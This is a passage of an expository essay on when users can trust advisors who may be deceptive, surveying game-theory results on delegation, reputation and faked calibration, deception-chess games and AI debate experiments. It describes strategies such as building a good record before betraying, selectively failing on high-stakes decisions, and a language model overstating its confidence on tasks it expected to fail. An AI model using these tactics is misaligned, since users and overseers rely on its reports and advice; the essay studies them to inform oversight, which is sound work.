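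When audits are more expensive, the best rule can be to audit mid-sized requests but approve the largest without auditing them. This works only if the boss lets some managers overspend even after an audit has revealed the right amount. If the boss can't commit to that, the simple threshold is again the best rule whenever audits are worth using.

All of this assumes that audits are always right. A deceptive advisor that can fool the audit would gain from a rule that approves large requests once they pass it, because the threshold would no longer limit the damage.

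### Why these rules can fail against an enemy

These arrangements work because the advisor shares some of the user's goals. The manager wants to spend too much, but still wants to spend more on projects that need more. The boss also knows the size and direction of the bias and can subtract it. If the boss knew only that the manager's proposals were off by 20, a proposal of 50 could mean that the right amount is 30 or 70.

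A hostile advisor can exploit a rule designed for one who is merely biased. In the spending example, the boss expects proposals between 20 and 80 under the veto rule. A hostile manager can propose about 80 when the right amount is below 50 and about 20 when it is above. If the boss keeps approving, the typical error is 57, almost twice the error from ignoring the manager and always spending 50. To minimize expected squared error, the boss should use the rule only if the manager is at least 82% likely to be merely biased.

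*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) shows that an advisor can be useful even if it wants the same outcome whatever the facts are. In the paper's example, a mild policy and an aggressive one are equally likely to be right. The right policy is worth 1 to the user, the wrong one −3 and doing nothing 0. The advisor always gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from nothing. The user promises to approve any mild proposal and to toss a coin to decide whether to approve an aggressive one. Either proposal then gives the advisor 1 on average, so it has no reason to lie. If it always proposes the right policy, the user gets 0.75 on average.

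But this advisor has no reason to tell the truth either. An advisor with even a slight wish to hurt the user would always name the wrong policy, and the user would lose 2.25 on average. The user would need to be at least 75% sure that an indifferent advisor would choose to help. The coin toss also has to be binding. Otherwise, a user who believed an aggressive proposal would approve it every time, and an advisor who expected that would always propose the aggressive policy.

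The models also assume that both sides understand the rules and act in their own best interest. But training may have given an AI system habits that don't fit any stable goal, and a user under pressure may break a promise the arrangement depends on. These failures matter less when the user can check each suggestion directly.

Halac and Yared's result for an extreme bias is the most relevant to a hostile advisor. A manager who always wants to spend as much as possible will take the largest unchecked amount on offer. The boss should therefore fix one amount for everything unchecked, instead of offering a range, and allow more only after an audit. An enemy would likewise choose the most harmful option left open to it, so a user who is sure of facing one should take the default action on everything they can't check.

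## Judging the advisor by its record

A user who can't check a suggestion may still know how the advisor's earlier suggestions turned out. This outcome feedback is an obvious basis for trust, and it works well against incompetence, because a bad surgeon can't get good results just by choosing to. But a deceptive advisor gives good advice for as long as that serves its purpose, so a good record is evidence of honesty only if a deceptive advisor would not have found it worthwhile to build the same record.

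### Gifts that a deceptive advisor would not make

Miller and colleagues use a story, perhaps apocryphal, from the siege of Rome in 508 BC to show how an honest advisor might separate itself from a deceptive one. The besiegers captured Scaevola, a Roman who had tried to kill their king. He told the king that Rome would keep sending assassins. The king doubted this because few men would volunteer for a mission likely to end in torture. Scaevola then held his right hand in a fire until it burned off, without showing pain. The king released him and offered Rome peace.

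An honest advisor can prove itself less painfully in a game with many doors. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The advisor names a door, the user opens one, and they repeat this once. Miller and colleagues show that if the advisor is likely enough to be honest, an honest advisor will name the door with the great prize in its first suggestion. The user then trusts the second suggestion only if they found the great prize in the first round.

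Suppose the user can open two of ten doors, and two of the ten hide prizes worth 10 and 1. If a deceptive advisor names an empty door first, the user must guess among the other nine, which is worth about 1.2 on average. If it names the larger prize first to win trust, the user gets 10, and the advisor can then only steer the user away from the smaller prize. A deceptive advisor would therefore never name the larger prize first, so finding it there proves that the advisor is honest. Following the first suggestion is better than guessing at both doors whenever the chance that the advisor is honest is above 10%.

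Miller and colleagues then add a trap that goes off only if the user opens its door second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. They argue that the user can then no longer tell an honest advisor from a deceptive one. If an honest advisor could do anything to make the user trust its second suggestion, a deceptive advisor would have reason to do the same, because it could then send the user into the trap.

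The rules as Miller and colleagues state them seem to allow an exception if the user can recognise the trap on opening its door. An honest advisor could name the trap door first, when opening it is harmless. A deceptive advisor would not copy this, because it would lose its only way to harm the user. The user could then trust the second suggestion and collect the great prize, missing only the small one. If the trap is set after the first door is open, the exception disappears and their argument holds. With a trap that takes away 100, a user who was 90% sure of the advisor is still only 90% sure after winning the great prize. The user can expect to lose about 9 by following the second suggestion and about 11 by guessing.

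An advisor can prove its honesty by giving the user more than it could later take, or by giving up the means of taking it. Very valuable help doesn't prove honesty if a later trap would be worth even more to a hostile advisor, because such an advisor would have reason to give the same help.

### When it pays to wait

The same comparison applies to ordinary decisions of different sizes. Suppose good advice gains the user 1 on a first decision and K on a second, bad advice loses the same amounts, and a deceptive advisor gains whatever the user loses. The user follows the first suggestion, and follows the second only if the first was good. A deceptive advisor that lies on the first decision gains 1 and has no influence on the second. If it is honest first and then lies, it loses 1 and gains K, for a total of K − 1, so waiting is better whenever K is above 2. Every advisor then has a perfect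 record at the second decision, so a user who began 60% sure of the advisor's honesty is still 60% sure.

If the chance that the advisor is honest is 60%, the user should follow the second suggestion anyway. Below 50%, the user should be more careful. Suppose the chance is 40% and K is 10. A user who always follows both suggestions loses 2.2 on average, because a deceptive advisor lies twice. A user who trusts every advisor that was right the first time still loses 1 on average. The user does better by following the second suggestion at random, one time in five, when the first was good. A deceptive advisor then gains nothing by waiting until the second suggestion to lie, and the user ends up 0.6 ahead on average. Never following the second suggestion would be worse, because a deceptive advisor would have no reason to be honest about the first.

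A deceptive advisor has to give up more to build a longer record. If the user demands n good suggestions worth 1 each before trusting the advisor with a decision worth K, an advisor that waits until then to deceive gains K − n. For a decision worth 100, the user would need to demand about a hundred good suggestions to remove the incentive to wait. Only suggestions that made a real difference count towards the hundred, since the advisor loses almost nothing by giving sound advice on unimportant decisions.

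Sobel's theory of when to exploit a reputation also explains why people build one. When others are unsure of someone's motives, that person can show they are reliable only through their actions. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, apply the idea to politics, where an enemy has an incentive to act like a friend to gain more opportunities later. A user who controls the size of the decisions might consult the advisor on larger ones as it builds a record. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that rising stakes can keep communication honest, though in their model the advisor is unsure of the listener's motives.

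In Sobel's model, a single lie exposes the advisor. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends the model to insiders whose information is imperfect, so even honest advice often turns out badly. Investors can't tell a lie from an honest mistake, which lets an opportunist manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

An advisor's record can be slow to reveal deception. Suppose an honest advisor's suggestions succeed 80% of the time. A deceptive advisor gives equally good advice nine times in ten and otherwise gives advice that succeeds only 20% of the time, so its overall success rate is 74%. Because the two rates are close, each failure multiplies the odds that the advisor is honest by 0.77, and each success multiplies them by 1.08. If the advisor is deceptive, it takes about 220 suggestions on average to reduce those odds tenfold.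 By then it has lied about 22 times, presumably on the decisions where lying did the most harm.

### Honest advisors who protect their names

Judging an advisor by its record can also make honest advice worse. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers an advisor who wants exactly what the user wants but whom the user suspects of bias. One example is a financial advisor who may be trying to offload surplus stock of a risky asset. A biased advisor always wants the user to invest more. The user asks whether to invest, later sees how the asset did, and then asks the same advisor about a second decision.

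Suppose the user thinks the advisor equally likely to be honest or biased, honest advisors are right 75% of the time and say what they believe, and biased ones always recommend investing. Morris's formulas then give the advisor's reputation after each result:

| Advice | Result | Chance that the advisor is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | The advice was right | 43% |
| Invest | The advice was wrong | 20% |
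| Don't invest | Either | 100% |

Recommending the asset damages the advisor's reputation even when the recommendation is right. An honest advisor who sees a good investment may therefore advise against it, so that the user will listen next time. Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough, the first advice carries no information. This happens because the honest advisor cares about the user's later decisions, and caring more about them makes the problem worse.

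Users might therefore be better off without a record. Morris finds that keeping one makes biased advisors behave better, to protect their reputations, and helps users learn about the advisor. But it may also lead honest advisors to hold back what they know, and any of these three effects can be the largest. The damage is limited, because the advice becomes worthless only when the current decision is unimportant compared with later ones.

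The result also depends on the suspected bias having a known direction. If the deceptive advisor wants the opposite of what the user wants, as in Sobel's model, telling the truth doesn't make an honest advisor look bad, and there is always an equilibrium in which the honest advisor tells the truth. A user facing an enemy has less reason to worry about Morris's problem, but can recreate it by assuming that sabotage always looks the same, for example by treating every chess sacrifice as a sign of treachery.

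### How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass

Many advisors give probabilities, and a common way to judge these advisors is to check their calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when the forecast chance of rain is 70%, on about 20% of the days when it is 20%, and so on. A user can apply this test without knowing anything about the weather. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports them is certain to pass it in the long run, whatever the weather is like.

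A forecaster who knows nothing can pass it too. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with an easier test, which compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. The ignorant forecaster says 100% when the average forecast so far is too low, 0% when it is too high and 50% when it is right. The gap between the average forecast and the share of rainy days then shrinks whatever the weather does. Anyone reading these forecasts would see that they were absurd, but the test compares only the averages.

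Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that full calibration can be faked as well. Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, give their method for a simple case. The only allowed forecasts are 25% and 75%, and the forecaster passes if, in the long run, it rains on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. If either forecast has a good enough record, the forecaster uses it. If both are failing, the forecaster picks one at random, with better odds for the one that is failing less. Rain helps the 75% record and hurts the 25% record, and a dry day does the reverse. With the right odds, these effects balance on average whatever the weather, and both failures shrink toward zero over time. The method works because the weather can't depend on the random choice.

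A more general argument shows that replacing calibration with a cleverer test of the same kind won't help. Alvaro Sandroni used it in 2003 for every test that reaches a verdict in finite time. Suppose a test passes true experts at least 99% of the time, whatever process produces the data, and imagine a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and nature tries to make the forecaster fail:

1. If nature had to choose the process first and reveal it, the forecaster could simply report the true probabilities. The forecaster would then pass at least 99% of the time, because the test is fair to experts.
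2. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player in a game of pure conflict who may choose at random can do essentially as well moving first as moving second.
3. The forecaster therefore has a random way of choosing forecasts that passes almost 99% of the time, whatever nature does and without knowing anything about it.

In the terms of the earlier calculation, h is at least 0.99 for every true expert, and an ignorant forecaster can raise d to almost the same value. A pass then barely changes the odds that the forecaster is an expert.

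Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to every test that uses only the data and forecasts made so far, even with unlimited data. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) covers tests that examine the entire infinite record, subject to a technical condition that excludes only very strange tests. Exceptions exist if one accepts the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians prove that objects exist without constructing them, so these exceptions can't be used in practice.

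### Tests that catch the ignorant, and their price

One escape is for the tester to demand a complete theory in advance, rather than just a forecast each day. The theory gives the probability of rain after every possible history, including those that won't happen. Pomatto shows how this helps with a test about swans. Under any theory, the chance that the first n swans are white but a later one is black shrinks towards zero as n grows. The tester reads the expert's theory and picks an n for which this chance is below 1%. The expert fails only if the first n swans are white and a later one is black, so a true expert fails less than 1% of the time.

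An ignorant forecaster might choose at random among fifty theories, each with its own n. If the number of white swans reaches the largest n and the next swan is black, all fifty theories fail, and choosing at random has not helped.

This guarantee is weak, because it means only that some possible data would expose the fraud. If the first swan is black, everybody passes, and if every swan is white, the tester waits forever for a reason to fail someone. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that rarely rejects a true expert and that no random choice of theories can be sure to pass. In the strongest version that Pomatto describes, the data that would expose a fraud are "large" in a topological sense, but not necessarily likely. Such tests may also take unlimited time to reach a verdict.

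No human forecaster could write down a complete theory of the weather. A program comes closer to providing one, because a tester could freeze a copy and see what it forecasts from invented histories. This would make it harder for the program to adjust its forecasts to its past errors without the tester noticing.

A user with some beliefs about the world can test an expert without asking for a complete theory. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) describes a test in which the user assigns a starting probability to each process that might be producing the data, makes daily forecasts from these probabilities, and compares them with the expert's. Suppose the user forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day for 30 days and the expert forecasts 80%. Each rainy day multiplies the expert's score by 1.6, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.4. The final score is about 325 if it rains on 24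 days and about 0.001 if it rains on only 15.

To pass, the expert must end up with a score above 1 and keep disagreeing with the user by enough. Without the second condition, a fraud could guess until a lucky streak put the score above 1, then copy the user's forecasts forever. Stewart proves that, according to the user's beliefs, an ignorant forecaster has no chance of passing, whatever strategy it uses.

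True experts can fail this test if the user would quickly have learned the right probabilities alone. That seems a minor problem, because such a user hardly needs the expert. A more serious problem is that the guarantee holds only if the user's starting beliefs leave enough to learn. If the user thinks only two processes are possible, and equally likely, an ignorant forecaster can pick one and pass about half the time. Stewart's result also concerns what happens in the limit, so it doesn't establish how good a month-long record has to be.

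Other researchers have limited the ignorant forecaster's computing power, which makes the record too hard to fake. This offers little reassurance to a user whose advisor is more capable than they are.

### Ignorance is a different problem from hostility

These theorems are about telling an expert from someone who knows nothing. They assume that the forecaster knows the test, that the test must be fair to a true expert whatever process produces the data, and that the forecaster supplies only probabilities, so they don't show that every record can be faked. For example, an ignorant forecaster can offset past errors by adjusting the next probability, a trick that wouldn't help an ignorant chess advisor find winning moves. If the player keeps winning games that they would have lost alone, the advice is good, whatever the advisor may intend later.

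Unlike the ignorant forecaster, a deceptive advisor usually knows the truth, so it could pass even Stewart's test by reporting the right probabilities until it is ready to lie.

An advisor may be able to harm the user from the start while keeping a good record. Suppose it gives each of 100 suggestions a 90% chance of success, and 90 of them succeed. It is perfectly calibrated, but it may have chosen which ten would fail. If the user loses 20 on each failure and gains 1 on each success, the overall loss is 110. The user can make this harder by keeping separate records for large and small decisions, so that the advisor has to be calibrated on the large ones too.

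When the stakes are equal, calibration protects the user even if the advisor is faking it. Suppose a success gains 1, a failure loses 1, and the user follows only suggestions with a stated chance of success above 50%. If the numbers stay calibrated, more than half of the accepted suggestions succeed, so the user does better than by rejecting everything, whatever the advisor knows or intends. The impossibility theorems are therefore less alarming for a user who wants to avoid losses than for one who wants to identify experts. The protection lasts only while the advisor stays calibrated, which a good past record doesn't guarantee.

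### Rejected advice leaves no record

Selective trust creates another problem, because the user usually learns only how the accepted suggestions turned out. The check in the running example passes half of the honest suggestions and a tenth of the deceptive ones. If both kinds are equally likely, the user accepts 30 suggestions in 100 and can find out that 25 were good and 5 were harmful. The 70 rejected suggestions include another 25 good ones, but the user can't learn how much good advice the check rejects, because nobody sees what those suggestions would have done.

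A user who follows only some suggestions often can't learn how the rejected ones would have turned out. Following every suggestion avoids this gap but exposes the user to all the harm from bad advice. Rejecting every suggestion produces no results to judge the advisor by, so a user who stops listening after a few unlucky results may never discover that the advisor was honest. The gap is smaller when the user can see the results without following the advice. An investor who ignores a tip can still look up the share price a year later, but a patient who declines an operation can't see how it would have gone.

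An advisor can protect its record by influencing what the user tries. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do each task herself or pay an AI agent to attempt it. The agent reports high or low confidence, earns its fee whether or not it succeeds, and is either honest or out to maximise its fees. The user sees how well the agent does only if she hires it. An agent can therefore protect its reputation by understating its confidence, so that she does the task herself and doesn't see the agent fail. In the model, this happens only if she believes that fewer than half of agents are honest.

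Overstating confidence is the more common temptation. Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium. If the user believed every report, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, so an agent that expected to fail could safely claim confidence. They also had a language model play the agent and told it how likely it was to succeed at each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By their calculation, this eliminated 68% of the value of delegating. About 71% of that loss came from information missing from the reports, so the user could not have recovered it by understanding the agent's habits.

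Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks what an outside observer can learn when nobody tries the rejected options. His main example is a government that makes decisions and an opposition that proposes alternatives. One side knows everything the other knows and more, but the observer doesn't know which. Each period both sides choose an option, and the observer sees both choices but only the result of the government's. The observer uses a scoring test, which gives each period a number based on the two choices and the visible result, and picks a winner from the average over time. Both sides care only about winning.

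If the decision-maker and the advisor choose at the same time, a scoring test can identify which is better informed. With two options, the decision-maker's score rises by the value of the result when their choices match and falls by that value when they differ. The decision-maker therefore tries to match the advisor's choice, while the advisor tries to avoid a match. How often each side should choose an option depends on the option's value, so the better informed side can exploit the other's mistakes.

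However, the test leads to bad decisions. Suppose both sides know that one option is worth 10 and the other 1. The decision-maker should choose the first, but in the matching game that choice is predictable, and the stakes make the loss large when the two sides' choices differ. In equilibrium the decision-maker chooses it only one time in eleven and obtains about 1.8 on average. Babichenko proves that this kind of loss is unavoidable. With two options, no scoring test that always identifies the better informed side can also guarantee more than half of the welfare that good decisions would produce, and tossing a coin already guarantees half.

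If one side chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test can identify the better informed side in general. In one of Babichenko's examples, a safe option is worth 2 and a risky one is worth 1 or 3. The decision-maker chooses first, using a hint that is right 75% of the time, and takes the risky option only when the hint favours it. In one version, the adviser knows nothing. In the other, the adviser has the same hint and also knows which of the rejected risks would have paid off. The visible record is the same in both versions, with half of the risks taken and three quarters of those succeeding. The ignorant adviser can object to the rejections exactly as the informed one would, and nobody can prove either wrong.

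In selective trust, the order is usually reversed and the advisor speaks first. Babichenko shows that identification becomes possible again if the default action has a known result and the only alternative is risky. The test scores the advisor only when the user takes the risk. It compares the result with that of the safe option, then credits the advisor if its advice for or against the risk was right and blames it if the advice was wrong.

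To win this test, however, a better informed user has to follow advice they know is bad, because taking the risk is the only way to expose it. When the advice is right, the user should choose the safe option so that the advisor gets no credit. This is almost the reverse of selective trust, in which the user would keep rejecting the bad suggestions that could have shown the advisor to be unreliable.

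The half-of-welfare result applies only to scoring tests, which treat every period alike. Babichenko describes a different test for simultaneous choices that uses only periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. In 10,000 periods only 100 are tests, and in the rest the decision-maker can have a small incentive to choose well. This test almost always identifies the better informed side, with almost no long-run loss. Letting the two sides take turns deciding would also work, as would asking both to forecast the result of the decision-maker's choice. The better informed side will win that forecasting contest because its errors will be smaller. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which concern a forecaster with no competitor.

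All of these results are about determining who knows more when both sides are trying to look well informed. A deceptive advisor may know far more than the user and be willing to prove it. In that case, identifying the better informed party would not help the user decide whether to listen.

A user working alone can eventually learn how much good advice the check discards by occasionally following a rejected suggestion at random. In the running example, where good advice gains 10 and bad advice loses 20, following a rejected suggestion would lose about 9.3 on average if the advisor is as likely to be honest as not. Trying one rejected suggestion in twenty would lower the average gain from filtering from 1.5 per suggestion to about 1.2. But a deceptive advisor that knew of the practice could make the suggestions it expected to be rejected disastrous and wait for the user to try one. Such trials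 make sense only where the user could tolerate the worst result or can test a suggestion without acting on it. A chess player, for example, can set up the position again after the game and play the rejected move against a strong program.

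## Comparing several advisors, and what the chess games showed

A user who can't learn enough from one advisor's record can ask another advisor the same question. If the two answers are incompatible, at least one advisor is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

The user can still act on agreement between advisors. Suppose each of two advisors is 70% likely to be honest, independently of the other. Honest advisors always name the same good suggestion, and deceptive ones have settled on the same harmful one. The two then agree 58% of the time, and a suggestion they agree on is 84% likely to be good. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be the honest one. At the earlier stakes, where good advice gains 10 and bad advice loses 20, a user who follows only agreed suggestions gains 3.1 on average, compared with 1 for a user who trusts a single advisor.

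Most of this benefit comes from the advisors being independent. Two copies of the same AI system are probably both honest or both deceptive, so their agreement is little evidence of honesty. A deceptive advisor can also block an honest one's good suggestions by disagreeing. The user is then no worse off than without advice, but denying the user good advice may be enough for a hostile advisor.

### Reports that ought to match

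Disagreement can also keep advisors honest, if they expect it to leave them worse off. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) analysed two experts who share goals that differ from the user's. The experts choose what to investigate, see the results and report to the user separately. Neither can commit to telling the truth, yet an equilibrium exists in which both choose the same investigation and report its results truthfully.

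In one example, the user thinks a claim is 45% likely, and the investigation will change that to either 30% or 60%. A lone expert would misreport, because after each result the expert prefers the action that the user would take after the other one. If there are two experts and only one misreports, their reports don't match. The user can't tell who lied and takes a compromise action, which both experts like less than the action the user would take if both told the truth. Each expert therefore does better by being truthful, as long as the other is.

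This works only if both experts have seen the same evidence, because a mismatch is no sign of a lie if their information is unrelated. The user also needs a response that both experts dislike, regardless of what they have seen. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response always exists for the investigation the experts would most like to carry out, but not for every investigation. In the example, the experts no longer report truthfully if they learn for certain whether the claim is true.

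The proof covers only an expert who lies alone, and the method would fail if the experts colluded. In the example, if both experts swapped their reports, the reports would still match and a trusting user would do what both experts wanted.

The method also doesn't help when both advisors are outright enemies of the user. Atakan and colleagues show that the user can gain from comparing reports only where the advisors could gain from informing the user, and an enemy never gains from that. If one advisor is an enemy and the other is honest, the enemy may welcome a mismatch that makes the user ignore both.

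### Testing forecasters together

An ignorant forecaster who takes a calibration test alone can fake a pass. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, showed that faking is much harder when a true expert takes the test too. Their test groups the days by what all the forecasters said. One group might be the days when one forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain and another gives 30%. It can't rain on both 40% and 30% of those days in the long run, so if this pair of forecasts keeps recurring, at least one forecaster will fail.

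A true expert is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. When an expert is present, an ignorant forecaster can pass only by staying close to the expert's forecasts from some point on, without hearing them first, because everyone announces at the same time. This is possible if the chance of rain hardly ever changes. But Feinberg and Stewart prove that any given strategy for faking works only for a set of weather processes that is "small" in a topological sense.

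The test takes about 250 days to distinguish a 40% chance from a 30% chance with 95% reliability, but only seven days to distinguish 80% from 20%.

A stricter version of the test stops two forecasters from both passing even if none of the forecasters is an expert, except on a small set of weather records. But it also fails some true experts, and it works only if the forecasters don't coordinate their random choices. Otherwise they could act as a single forecaster and pass together. As with the tests of a single forecaster, a deceptive advisor could pass either version by forecasting honestly until it was ready to lie.

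### The chess game that the user won

In the 2023 chess games, three people advised one player in a shared online chat. All three were much stronger than the player, and two were trying to make the player lose.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| User | Alex, rated roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Honest advisor | Zane, the organiser | Conor |
| Deceptive advisors | Aphyer and Adam | Blake and Henri |
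| Advisors' ratings | roughly 1500–1600 | about 1900 on the site Chess.com |
| Opponent | the program Komodo 12, perhaps 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

According to Zane's account of the first game in *Deception Chess*, someone else drew the roles and privately told each advisor their role, so the two deceptive advisors had to work out who was on their side. They started by suggesting good moves because neither wanted to be exposed early.

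White's first big mistake came on move 17, when Alex advanced a pawn on Adam's suggestion. Zane, the honest advisor, had looked at two of Black's possible replies but missed the one Komodo played, and so did not stop the move.

On move 21, Zane wanted to put the queen on an aggressive square, and Adam seemed to agree. Aphyer also thought this was clearly the best move but, to mislead Alex, said that the queen could get trapped there and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex believed Aphyer and chose a quieter square. Analysis with a chess program later showed that the queen really could have been trapped and that the quieter move was best, so the honest advisor and the majority had both been wrong. Aphyer commented that evil AIs "will accidentally save us from doom while trying to trick us".

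On move 30, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simpler, winning position. Everyone was suspicious, and Alex played something else. This false rejection did little harm because Komodo had just given away a pawn and made another simple mistake, and Alex soon won.

Alex said afterwards that the strategy was to judge the moves rather than test the advisors. This meant avoiding risky positions even when most advisors recommended them, and treating agreement among all three as a strong signal. Relying on unanimous agreement is sound when at least one advisor is known to be honest, because that advisor must support the suggestion, but the honest advisor can still miss dangers.

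Alex found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones, and noticed playing better than usual. If the rough ratings are right, a player of Alex's strength would score only about 9% against that opponent without advice, so the advice probably helped.

But Alex put 70% on Aphyer being the honest advisor. Aphyer had planned to build trust by being almost entirely honest and then betray Alex later, and thought the sabotage would quite likely have succeeded if Komodo had lasted another 15 moves. At least once, Alex did not ask the other advisors before playing a move that Aphyer had mentioned as an alternative. So Alex was not judging only the moves, and the misplaced trust might well have mattered in a longer game.

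Zane wondered whether an honest advisor should avoid suggesting good moves that look suspicious, but thought it risky to help someone by being less than honest with them. One reader proposed that the advisor name the best move, admit that it looks suspicious and recommend a safer one instead. Deceptive advisors also had to consider how their advice would look. Adam kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was bad, and later explained that backing down would have looked odd, because an honest advisor would not give way to people who were probably lying.

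### The game that the user lost

Max, who played Black in the second game, was unsure of chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one the advisors had suggested. On move 17, Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed Blake and Henri.

The decisive mistake came on move 22. Blake suggested using a knight to capture a rook, and Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. The group was running out of time, and Max took the rook immediately. White's queen captured Max's queen on the next move, and White gave checkmate on move 34.

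Max said afterwards that Blake had clearly been lying, but had not realised there were two liars. After learning this, Max correctly named Henri with 90% confidence. Max lost even though he or she identified both liars, while the player who trusted a liar won. Max may have become sure about Blake only after the disaster, and knowing who is lying helps only if the user has time to act on it.

Zane worried that the deceptive advisors seemed to have a bigger advantage when the skill gap was wider. Conor and the deceptive advisors could rarely discuss more than a move or two with Max, so they argued about general strategy, where Conor found it harder to justify good advice. One reader concluded that debate between AIs is a poor safety technique, because both sides can appeal to general principles when the right choice depends on details the user can't follow. But the decisive blunder lost the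 queen one move later, so with a few calm minutes Conor could probably have shown Max the danger on the board.

Readers also disagreed about whether the game was a fair test. Zane saw the confusion about notation and the short time limit as flaws in the experiment. One reader replied that people who take advice from AI will also make basic errors and run out of time, and that a good advisor should anticipate this. Another objected that a complete beginner who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even with three honest advisors.

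Games with only honest advisors would help to settle the question. A commenter had proposed some before the experiment began, but Zane never organised a third game. If beginners lost with only honest advisors too, Max's defeat would be weak evidence about deception, but if they usually won, it would be hard to blame the notation.

### How little two games can show

One win in two games is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The two games also differed in the user's skill, the advisors and the opponent, so they can't show which difference mattered. The advisors weren't close to superhuman in either game.

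Keren's simulations help estimate how many games a real test would need. In them, one well-timed strong move raised White's average score from 0.51 to about 0.71. Keren thinks people would gain less because they are worse than programs at turning an advantage into a win, and suggests 0.63 as a cautious estimate. Reliably detecting a change from 0.51 to 0.63 would take about 270 games with the strong move and 270 without it.

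Keren measured only how much suggestions helped, so the idea that a few bad ones could do similar harm is an inference. It is plausible because one capture was enough to lose the second game, but a bad suggestion does harm only if the user accepts it and the opponent takes advantage of it.

The simulations also help explain Aphyer's failure. Keren's best rule has the helper step in only when the estimated gain is at least as large as the gain it expects from waiting. A deceptive advisor has to make the same comparison, and Aphyer got it wrong by expecting the game to last longer than it did.

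### Telling a strong program from a weak one

A commenter on the first game suggested leaving out the lying at first and finding out whether people can tell good advice from merely decent advice. The player would take part in three kinds of games:

1. The player uses one chess program of about their own strength as an advisor, then a series of stronger ones. This shows how well the player does with each.
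2. The player gets advice from two of these programs without knowing which is stronger, and sees only their preferred moves and scores.
3. The player also sees the sequences of moves that each program expects, or can use both programs in any way, including playing them against each other.

A player who can tell the programs apart should do nearly as well with the pair as with the stronger program alone, while one who is guessing should do much worse. The commenter asked whether it is easier to distinguish programs rated 1800 and 2100 or ones rated 2700 and 3300, and whether there is a level beyond which the player is always guessing. A player might even side with the weaker program because its suggestions are closer to their own thinking.

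A single move may reveal little about an advisor's strength. The commenter divides chess skill into about ten levels, each 300 rating points wide, and a whole game distinguishes these levels reasonably well. If a game had 30 equally important moves, one move would distinguish fewer than two levels. In practice a few moves matter far more than the rest, so the user might learn almost nothing from most suggestions and a lot from a few.

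This experiment would be a useful baseline, because a player who can't tell a program rated 3300 from one rated 2700 would be very unlikely to notice the stronger one deliberately playing like the weaker. The commenter, though, did not plan to run the experiment and doubted that any result would change people's minds about larger questions.

### One advisor, or two who argue

In a spin-off of the chess games, readers chose between two moves, each defended by an imaginary AI. The organiser wrote the arguments for both the honest AI and the deceptive one in *AI debate*. Three readers, the strongest of them rated 2100, chose the deceptive AI's move in the first position, though the two moves were close in strength.

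In the second position, one reader could question both AIs and became 75% confident in the deceptive one. Its move turned an advantage worth about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. The reader had asked the honest AI several questions, but none about the reply that refuted the deceptive AI's move. The AIs answered the reader's questions but did not respond to each other.

Debate is supposed to fix that problem, because each advisor has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a judge, playing the user, questions a single advisor. They assign that advisor to defend the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half.

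The early experiments are now mainly of historical interest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with a single advisor than with a debate. In the 2023 experiment with human judges, many errors arose because the lone advisor obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger lone advisors and so became less accurate.

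Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Each person gave a first answer, spent three rounds with either one AI advisor or two opposing ones, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisors and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. The advantage of two advisors over one was 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

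The average for the single advisor hides a large difference between good and bad advice:

| Single advisor's position | Person's first answer | Right after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 75% |
| Wrong | Right | 49% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19% |

Overall, people ended up right 84% of the time when the advisor was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If they always responded this way, they would do as well with a single advisor that was right 70% of the time as with debate, and better with a more reliable one. Debate is therefore most useful when the user has little reason to trust either advisor.

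Debate's advantage comes partly from the experimental design, since one advisor in every debate defends the truth, whereas the lone advisor does so only half the time. A user with two real advisors has no such guarantee, because both may be deceptive and support the same falsehood.

A larger experiment on less familiar subjects produced a similar but weaker result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few were likely to know about. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and changed from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single advisor. The debate group started much lower, which makes its improvement look larger. With groups of this size, the 9-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance.

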